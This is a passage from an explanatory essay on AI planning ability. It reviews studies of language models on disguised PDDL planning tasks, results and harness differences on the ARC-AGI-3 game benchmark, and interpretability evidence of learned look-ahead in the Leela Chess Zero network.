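Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, came to the opposite conclusion. The 2026 version of their study uses eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, with 45 newly generated tasks in each. Many of the tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

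Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not run code or use other tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan, which did not have to be the shortest. Three classical planners ran on the same tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. The best was Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects.

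| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner on tasks with ordinary names and came within three tasks of it when the names were obfuscated. Scores with ordinary names don't reliably predict scores without them. GPT-5 solved 44 more ordinary tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but only ten more obfuscated ones, so it seems to have relied much more on the names.

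### When a model sees through the disguise

Random strings hide the names but leave the structure of the rules visible. In the small example above, `r7b` is the only predicate that takes two objects, so anyone who knows Blocksworld can guess that it means "on". `t9` takes no objects, so it must mean that the hand is empty. A model that works this out can use what it learned about Blocksworld in training.

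Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains. For example, it recognised Sokoban from a grid with things to push. It never identified the other four. The table shows its scores in each, with Scorpion Maidu's for comparison.

| Domain | Recognised in disguise? | Gemini, ordinary names | Gemini, random strings | Scorpion Maidu |
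|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | No | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | No | 45 | 44 | 30 |

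With the names removed, the model solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the others (134, down from 141). In the four domains it never recognised, it lost only four, one, one and one. If the model depended on recalling known domains, it should have lost fewer tasks where it recognised them. These results support Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that its ability does not come only from recalling domains.

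I would not put much weight on any single row, since the model had one try per task and its Transport score rose by four when the names were disguised. The lack of any mention of a known domain in the written reasoning also doesn't rule out that the model drew on something it had seen before. All eight domains are public, and a model could apply a familiar pattern without naming its source.

The written reasoning also shows how the model solves its tasks. Corrêa and colleagues describe a mixture of general problem-solving and domain-specific methods. In Blocksworld, the model often used a well-known routine of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This always works, and even with hundreds of blocks it only requires keeping careful track of them, without comparing alternatives. As with Blum and Kozen's maze rule, someone did the planning beforehand.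 The model would have done some planning of its own only if it devised the routine from the rules rather than remembering it.

The domain scores partly fit this picture. Gemini's biggest leads over Scorpion Maidu were in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same actions repeat. It trailed in Sokoban, where one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck and no comparable routine exists. But it also trailed in Miconic, even though carrying the passengers one at a time would work there. This may be because tasks with up to 470 passengers need very long plans.

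### What the extra reasoning is for

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for obfuscated tasks than for ordinary ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such reasoning in QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length. They gave it 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. The model solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names and 35% with the original Mystery words.

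The researchers recorded the model's activations for each renamed action as it reasoned. The activations for "attack" and the other stand-ins for "pick-up" became more alike over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, then levelled off, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and started chaining them together. They then averaged these later activations across sets of names and mixed them into the early reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points with some sets of names, but by less on average. At least part of the difficulty that obfuscation adds therefore comes from working out what the actions are, before the model starts combining them into a plan.

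The choice of names also matters a great deal. QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across the sets of names, and was lowest when the new words formed a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. With random strings, it recognised Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,000 to 20,000. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests where models had to predict the state of a game five steps ahead, across 35 games. Obfuscation lowered performance only mildly, with dictionary words lowering it most and random strings least.

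Misleading words therefore both remove helpful associations and add harmful ones. Corrêa and colleagues used random strings, so the small drops they found can't be compared directly with scores on Mystery Blocksworld. A fairer comparison is GPT-4's score of zero out of 600 on random strings in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then.

### Why other recent studies look so much worse

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) reported a much larger effect of renaming. The study used 40 Blocksworld problems, with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the predicate and action names replaced by meaningless tokens. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% (27 problems) to 40.0% (16 problems). The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold.

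Debnath and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model with no special training in extended reasoning. They capped its answers at 2,048 tokens and told it to return only the list of actions. QwQ-32B averaged about 16,000 tokens per Mystery problem, about eight times that cap. Kharlapenko and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct clearly show the value of such reasoning. This standard chat model, the same size as QwQ-32B and from the same family, solved 38% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the Mystery ones.

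The sample was also small, with 95% confidence intervals of 52% to 80% with ordinary names and 26% to 55% with every name replaced. On separately generated sets of 40 problems, the same model solved 30% in ordinary Blocksworld and 35% in Mystery Blocksworld, which Debnath and colleagues do not explain. They lacked the resources to test frontier models and make no claim about them. Their result shows that an older model with little room to reason still solves fewer problems after renaming, which is compatible with Corrêa and colleagues' findings.

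The other discouraging result involves GPT-5, so differences between models cannot explain it. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 undisguised instances of the 8-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one gap. GPT-5-Thinking did best, but it solved only 30% of the puzzles even with a prompt that demonstrated search on three examples. It solved 68% when it was given feedback on its errors, a hint about the length of the shortest solution and up to three more attempts.

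Schepanowski and Ling then tried to separate planning from knowledge of the rules. At each step they listed the legal moves and asked the model only to choose the best one. No model solved a single puzzle within 50 moves, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. This appears to be strong evidence that the models plan poorly, because they failed even when they could not make an illegal move.

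But the new set-up also took away the models' memory. Each move was a separate request that showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and the answer had to be a single number. A model that found a shortest solution at every request would still have succeeded, so the result does show that none of them did this reliably. However, a model that looked a few moves ahead and picked the most promising option could easily repeat the same positions, because it had no record of earlier ones. The prompt told it not to undo its last move, but that does not prevent longer loops. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the models can do in one continuous stretch of reasoning, where GPT-5-Thinking sometimes did solve the puzzle.

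Even so, 30% on a textbook puzzle is a poor score for a model that solved all 45 Spanner tasks. A simple routine works well in Spanner. The 8-puzzle is harder because the model must track the board exactly and every move disturbs earlier progress. Success in one familiar domain evidently does not guarantee success in another.

The newest model tested in any of these studies is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, so the scores probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

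Several language models now turn bare PDDL into valid plans without using tools, some of them more than 200 steps long, so "language models can't plan" is no longer true as a description of results. Kambhampati and colleagues' practical advice holds up better. A language model still can't guarantee that its plan is valid, which is why Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL. It also uses vastly more computing power than a classical planner, which often finishes in seconds on one processor core. Counting solved tasks cannot show whether the models meet the stricter conditions for planning.

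### New words and new structure

Renaming does not change a problem's structure. The renamed Blocksworld has the same states, dead ends and solutions, so a model can solve it by matching each new name to its role, applying a method it already knows and writing the answer in the new vocabulary. This mostly involves modelling the problem, and does not require planning in a domain unlike those in the training data.

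Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, compared the effects of new names and new problem structure. They trained a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) on problems from ten competition domains, and it solved 82.9% of new problems in those domains. A second copy, trained and tested with arbitrary names that changed from problem to problem, solved 71.4%. On two domains absent from the training data, neither copy solved any problems, even though the first still had meaningful names.

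In the new domains, the model's plans were mostly well-formed and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could apply unfamiliar rules one step at a time but could not choose steps that led toward the goal, so a faulty transition model is not the obvious explanation. Belcamino and colleagues also found that removing the step numbers and brackets from the training plans lowered the score in familiar domains to 72.2%, almost as much as removing the names did. Some of the drop from removing the names may therefore reflect sensitivity to the form of the text in general rather than reliance on what the names mean.

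Results from one small model on two new domains cannot show how a frontier model would behave, and training on more domains might have helped. The comparison does show that a model can handle new names and still fail completely on new structure. To test frontier models for general planning ability, researchers would need new domains whose rules are not those of a published problem with the names changed. They would also need to check that the model can predict the effects of single actions in those domains, since learned transitions often fail to carry over from one PDDL domain to another. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games, is a harder test because players must also discover the rules.

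## Unfamiliar games given without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, doesn't tell players the rules or the goal. They can learn what their actions do and what counts as winning only by playing. A renamed planning problem, by contrast, still comes with a full list of rules and a stated goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games made by human designers. Each has a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells, a few keys and levels that get harder, and some also have a pointer that can click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a check, they judged two games too alike if a single program could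 solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions put together.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition.

### What a player has to work out

In the public game cd82, a language model receives the board as text, along with a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The board shows a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. One key rotates the container and another applies paint. The player must recreate the pattern by rotating the container correctly each time before applying paint, but nothing on the screen explains this.

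ARC Prize divides the task into four abilities, which in cd82 look roughly like this:

- Exploring means pressing the keys to see what they do.
- Modelling means working out that the container's direction decides which side gets painted.
- Setting a goal means guessing that the pattern in the corner is the target.
- Planning means choosing a sequence of turns and dips that will produce it, and changing course if something unexpected happens.

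A low score can come from failing at any of these. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the most common failure was in modelling. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that the other applied paint, but it never combined the two facts into a method. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for a simulation of falling sand. In another game, ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that clicking teleported its character. The next level depended on what clicking actually did, and the model never recovered. Both models scored under 0.5% on the semi-private games, but a player with such a poor transition model would fail however well it planned.

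### How ARC Prize counts actions

If people typically need h actions for a level and a model needs a, the model's score for that level is (h/a)². A model that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people typically need, gives later levels more weight, and caps the credit for using fewer actions than people. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower the score.

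The human number comes from ten members of the public who tried each game for the first time. It is the median among those who finished the level, which makes it a demanding standard. When ARC Prize says that humans score 100%, it means that at least two people completed each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

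### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

A model plays through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
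|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | n/a |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four frontier models that ARC Prize tested at launch. The standard scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and the 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, are almost certainly adapter scores too. Small models still do badly, with Claude Haiku 5.5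 scoring 2.8% in October.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

### What the model remembers between moves

The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only its visible replies, where the model can leave itself notes. OpenAI found in July that the harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning between moves and, when the record gets too long, has the model's software summarise it instead of cutting it off.

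OpenAI had tried the same two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Before the changes, it had been working the game out again on every turn.

GPT-6 Astra has the same weights under both harnesses, so a single forward pass has the same capacity in each. The gap between the scores of 62.7% and 99.9% must come from what the model retains between moves. Much of the work behind the higher score is therefore spread over long stretches of reasoning, rather than done afresh in one forward pass or even one turn.

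The gap need not come entirely from lost plans, however. The discarded reasoning would also have contained ideas about the rules, and a model that has to rediscover the rules every turn will waste moves even if it plans well. An experiment could separate the two by giving the model a correct description of the rules at every turn while still deleting its plans. If that closed the gap, the gap came mostly from forgetting the rules.

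The scores at different levels of reasoning effort, which ARC Prize published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, complicate this further:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% under the adapter. That setting limits private reasoning, so the model may have planned in its visible replies rather than inside its forward passes. This would also explain why the none setting beat the low setting on the Standard harness, which keeps visible text but not private reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize doesn't explain the pattern, but counting the words in the replies would help test this explanation.

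### Notes, plans and few wasted moves

The replays show some of Astra's notes to itself, written in a compact notation it invented for each game. The notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and the next planned moves. In the game s5i5, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. Other notes tracked the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July and written its own equations for reflections.

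Under the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Testing an idea on the board uses up actions, so these low counts suggest that Astra worked out most consequences before it acted. Human testers had less reason to save actions, because ARC Prize paid them a bonus for each game they finished and none for using fewer actions. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for each game that a person attempted.

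The notes are good evidence for the first of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, that the model forms plans. They are less direct evidence for the other two. To test whether a plan guides the model's actions, a researcher could alter the note and see whether the moves change, much as others edit activations. A note containing one sequence of moves doesn't show whether the model considered others, so it is better evidence of look-ahead than of search.

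### Solvers that the models write

ARC Prize doesn't normally let models run code. In a separate test, it used a harness called PRO-LONG to give Astra a sandbox for running code. The model built a set of tools for each game, including search algorithms. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one that covered combat and another for the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the board.

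Other groups instruct models to work this way. The harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) prompts the model to write two functions. encode(grid) → z reduces the board to the few facts that matter, and predict(z, action) → z′, a transition model in readable code, computes what those facts will be after an action. Every turn, the model checks the prediction against the new board and repairs the code if they differ. Once it judges the code reliable, it searches for a plan by running predict on possible sequences of actions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% on ARC Prize's own, and saved such code in 22 of the 25 games.

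*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports 58% for GPT-5.5 with a similar method, in which the model also tries to simplify its code as it learns. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*), but when one model scored low on a game, they replayed it with the other and kept the better result.

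These combinations of model and program clearly plan, and anyone can read the code to see how. But the program does the searching while the network models the game, which is a considerable achievement without instructions. ARC Prize likewise describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

ARC Prize distrusts harnesses made for its games. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, then tested them on the full public set. A harness from Duke University let the model run code to search its record of past moves. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but the model scored 0% on BP35 with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that the models can read the boards well enough to play, and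 that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

The TR87 result supports the first conclusion, at least for that game. It also shows that a system can score 0% and still have a good deal of ability. The second conclusion needs more evidence than this pair of games provides. TR87 isn't one of the three games the builders reportedly worked from, so it is unclear whether it was familiar, and BP35 may be harder. A convincing comparison would need many seen and unseen games of similar difficulty.

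Later results also count against the strong form of the claim. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition, which uses hidden games, with 72.6%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that reached 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, without training on the test games. Systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can therefore do well on games their builders never saw. These results don't show whether such systems would do well outside ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize is right to keep their scores separate. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but not harnesses designed around the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.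 The Provider Adapter is acceptable by that standard.

### How unfamiliar the games really are

Memorised solutions can't explain near-perfect scores on hidden games unless the games leaked. ARC Prize makes companies agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible because the semi-private games pass through the companies' systems. Random or exhaustive trial and error isn't a plausible explanation either. The designers wanted random play to solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels, and a model that tried everything would lose most of its score or run out of moves.

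Training on similar games is harder to exclude. Developers can generate many puzzles in a known format, have a model solve them and train it on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning, though the prompt had not mentioned it. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before developers released any of the models that score well on it.

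Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, provides a partial check. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less in these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it seems to have recognized the rules rather than discovered them. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be a fluke and that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Ning accepted this but noted that the gains were far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. These results concern one model from July, so they don't show how the November models would do.

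Such training, if it covered thousands of varied games, might produce a real planner, as Hubinger and colleagues' toy model suggests. But it would also make the hidden games more like the training data, so success on them would be weaker evidence of general planning ability. Since the companies don't publish their training data, outsiders can't measure how much the hidden games differ from it. It's also unclear how the hidden games compare with the public ones. The launch paper describes the hidden games as much harder, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public ones as harder than the semi-private set.

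ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format and "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", unlike the real world. In a deterministic game, a player that knows the rules can predict exactly where a sequence of actions will lead, so it never has to weigh outcomes by how likely they are. High scores are therefore weak evidence of an ability to plan under uncertainty.

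They also do not show the mechanism. Even the written evidence is incomplete, because ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that passes from one move to the next under the Provider Adapter, where Astra did best.

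## Future moves inside a chess network

Researchers can study how GPT-6 Astra plans only through its notes and its moves. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is easier to study. Its network plays strong chess without writing anything down, and its developers publish the weights, so anyone can read and edit its activations.

As people normally use it, Leela is a chess engine that combines a trained network with a search program written by hand. The network takes in a position and returns a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw or a loss. The search program uses both to decide which continuations to explore, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move a with the highest

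Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through that move, P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a weight. A move therefore gets another visit if it has turned out well, or if it has a high policy probability and few visits. When the engine reaches a new position, it runs the network once and averages the resulting value into Q for every move along the path. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

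The engine plans using search written into its code, so its play doesn't show whether a network can learn to plan. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, therefore switched the search off and studied the network in a single forward pass. The network plays well even without search. A slightly smaller version that plays its policy's choice has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, well below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

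The network did learn from search, however. Training pushed its policy towards the share of visits each move had received in a search by an earlier version of Leela. The network received only these shares, not the lines the search had explored. It could match them by looking ahead itself or by learning what kind of move a search tends to favour, and training would reward either. This isn't model-free training, because the targets came from a search program that knew the rules, so we can't learn from Leela whether planning would develop without such help.

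Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a text transformer does for each token. In every layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square on its own. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Earlier layers might naturally store information about a move on those squares too, so they are a sensible place for researchers to look. *Chessformer* (2026) reports something similar in a related network, MAIA-3, where many of the features that respond to forks and pins are most active on the squares involved.

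### A knight sacrifice

One of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles shows what they were looking for. Chess players name squares by column and row, so h8 is the top right corner from White's side. The black king is on h8 with a pawn in front on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check, and Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn. That opens the h column, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's checkmate is the third move.

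If the network sacrifices the knight because of the rook's later move to h4, its activations should represent a rook on h4 while the real rook is still on d4.

To find positions where this was likely, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. Many could be solved by rule of thumb, so they ran a much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters, and discarded every puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning player's moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

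Activation patching also needs a second version of each position. A program tried a few hundred small changes per puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but made little difference to the weak network. In the knight puzzle, the second version has a pawn on h6, between the rook's future square and the king. The pawn blocks the mate, so the sacrifice just loses a knight. But the knight can still give check from g6, so a crude rule of preferring checks would favour that move in both versions.

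### From h4 back to g6

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered position into the original one, one square and layer at a time, and measured the change in the right move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In the knight puzzle, the early layers depend most on h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although it is still empty. In the late layers, g6 matters most because the network computes the knight move's score there.

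The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues patched whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square. This cut the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

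One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), mattered far more than the rest in carrying this information to the first move. An attention head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, each of which sets how much one square draws on another. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest number in L12H12 was the one that sets how much the first move's landing square draws on the third move's, such as g6 drawing on h4. Setting that number to zero, just one of about 1.5 million in the whole network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. That would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

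Jenner and colleagues also found heads that connect squares a particular piece could move between: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from its future square. In the knight puzzle, for example, it would use the rook heads to detect that a rook on h4 attacks the king. To test this, they took puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move and blocked the information that leaves the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that moved there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to need information about what the future move would lead to, which is the study's best evidence for evaluation, the hardest of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning.

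Finally, they trained a probe that takes the first move's landing square and predicts the third's. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe could score this high only because they had chosen puzzles with one clear continuation, but the comparison shows that the information comes from Leela's training and not from the probe.

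### What the selection leaves out

The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, which already consisted of unusually sharp positions. In the comments on his forum post about the study, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed "much less prevalent in random states", and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The study therefore shows that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does.

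The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, most of the effects were weaker, and zeroing the single number in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The head may therefore be partly specialised for sacrifices.

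Filtering puzzles with a weak network also may not remove those that a larger set of heuristics could solve. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it may store enough additional patterns to solve puzzles that the weak network can't.

All the experiments also followed a single line of play, so they tested for look-ahead but not for search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes searches, but he had only anecdotal evidence. He points out that a network could instead combine look-ahead with a heuristic, examining one promising line and falling back on a move that looks safe if that line fails.

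### Look-ahead or a long pattern

The study's most persistent critic, a LessWrong user called p.b., argued in the comments on Jenner's post that Leela might have learned multi-move patterns, and used the knight puzzle as an example. A network could first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h column. With more training, it would learn exceptions. The knight sacrifice fails if Black has a bishop on d2, which can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2, which guards h4. A network that applied this long rule would also have to use information about h4, so patching h4 would hurt it just as it hurts Leela.

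On this view, the difference is in how the network would handle a new case. Suppose no training game had included a piece blocking that mate. A network that looks ahead could combine what it has learned about bishops and about mates and reject the sacrifice, while a network with the long rule would play it and lose a knight.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A rule might cover only this mate on h4, any rook mate on the h column, any rook mate at all, or even a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Jenner put Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads seemed to operate across a broad range of positions. They agreed that Leela isn't running a fully general algorithm, but disagreed about whether a sufficiently broad pattern counts as look-ahead. None of the patching or probing results settles that question.

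p.b. did suggest an experiment that might. Train a network both to choose moves and to say whether a position leads to forced mate, but remove one tactical theme from the examples of forced mates. The network would still know the right moves. If it looks ahead, it should follow them to the end and recognise the mate, and if it relies on patterns, it should fail. Jenner expected success for a narrow theme and was unsure about a broad one. The test stayed a thought experiment, but it is a good one, because it asks whether the network can use knowledge of moves to reach a conclusion that its training never supplied.

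In September 2024, p.b. published a simpler test, based on Leela's value estimate, in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. If the policy gives up a knight because the network has calculated that mate follows, that estimate should be close to a certain win. p.b. collected 193,704 problems by human composers, who try to make the first move hard to guess, and narrowed them down to 1,895 with ordinary rules and only one winning move.

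Leela's policy chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate puzzles. But Leela's average predicted chance of winning was only about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. When White had far fewer pieces, the estimate fell to almost zero even where the policy had picked the winning move. Unlike people and search programs, Leela also solved long mates more often than short ones. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but accepted that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would also fit the data.

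Jenner answered that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, which got the first move right partly by luck because it was a natural move to try. His study had removed such cases by discarding any puzzle that the weak network could solve. Another possible cause of the length result, mentioned by p.b., is that composers of short mates have fewer moves to work with and so tend to put the surprise in the first one.

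The final version of the study by Jenner and colleagues adds that, in their selected puzzles, patching the third move's landing square lowered the predicted chance of winning as well as the probability of the right move. In those puzzles, at least, the value estimate depends on the same information about the future as the choice of move. Jenner and colleagues and p.b. can both be right, because the former tested forcing tactics that Leela solves with confidence and the latter tested artificial problems that it solves about half the time. p.b.'s results are good evidence that Leela's look-ahead often fails to reach the mate in unusual positions, but not that Leela has no look-ahead. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength.

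### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles and to positions with two good options. Cruz reports that Leela processes information up to the seventh move, which is the winning player's fourth. The evidence for the fifth move is fairly solid, since patching its landing square had an effect in most kinds of five-move puzzle. For the seventh move, patching had only a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network.

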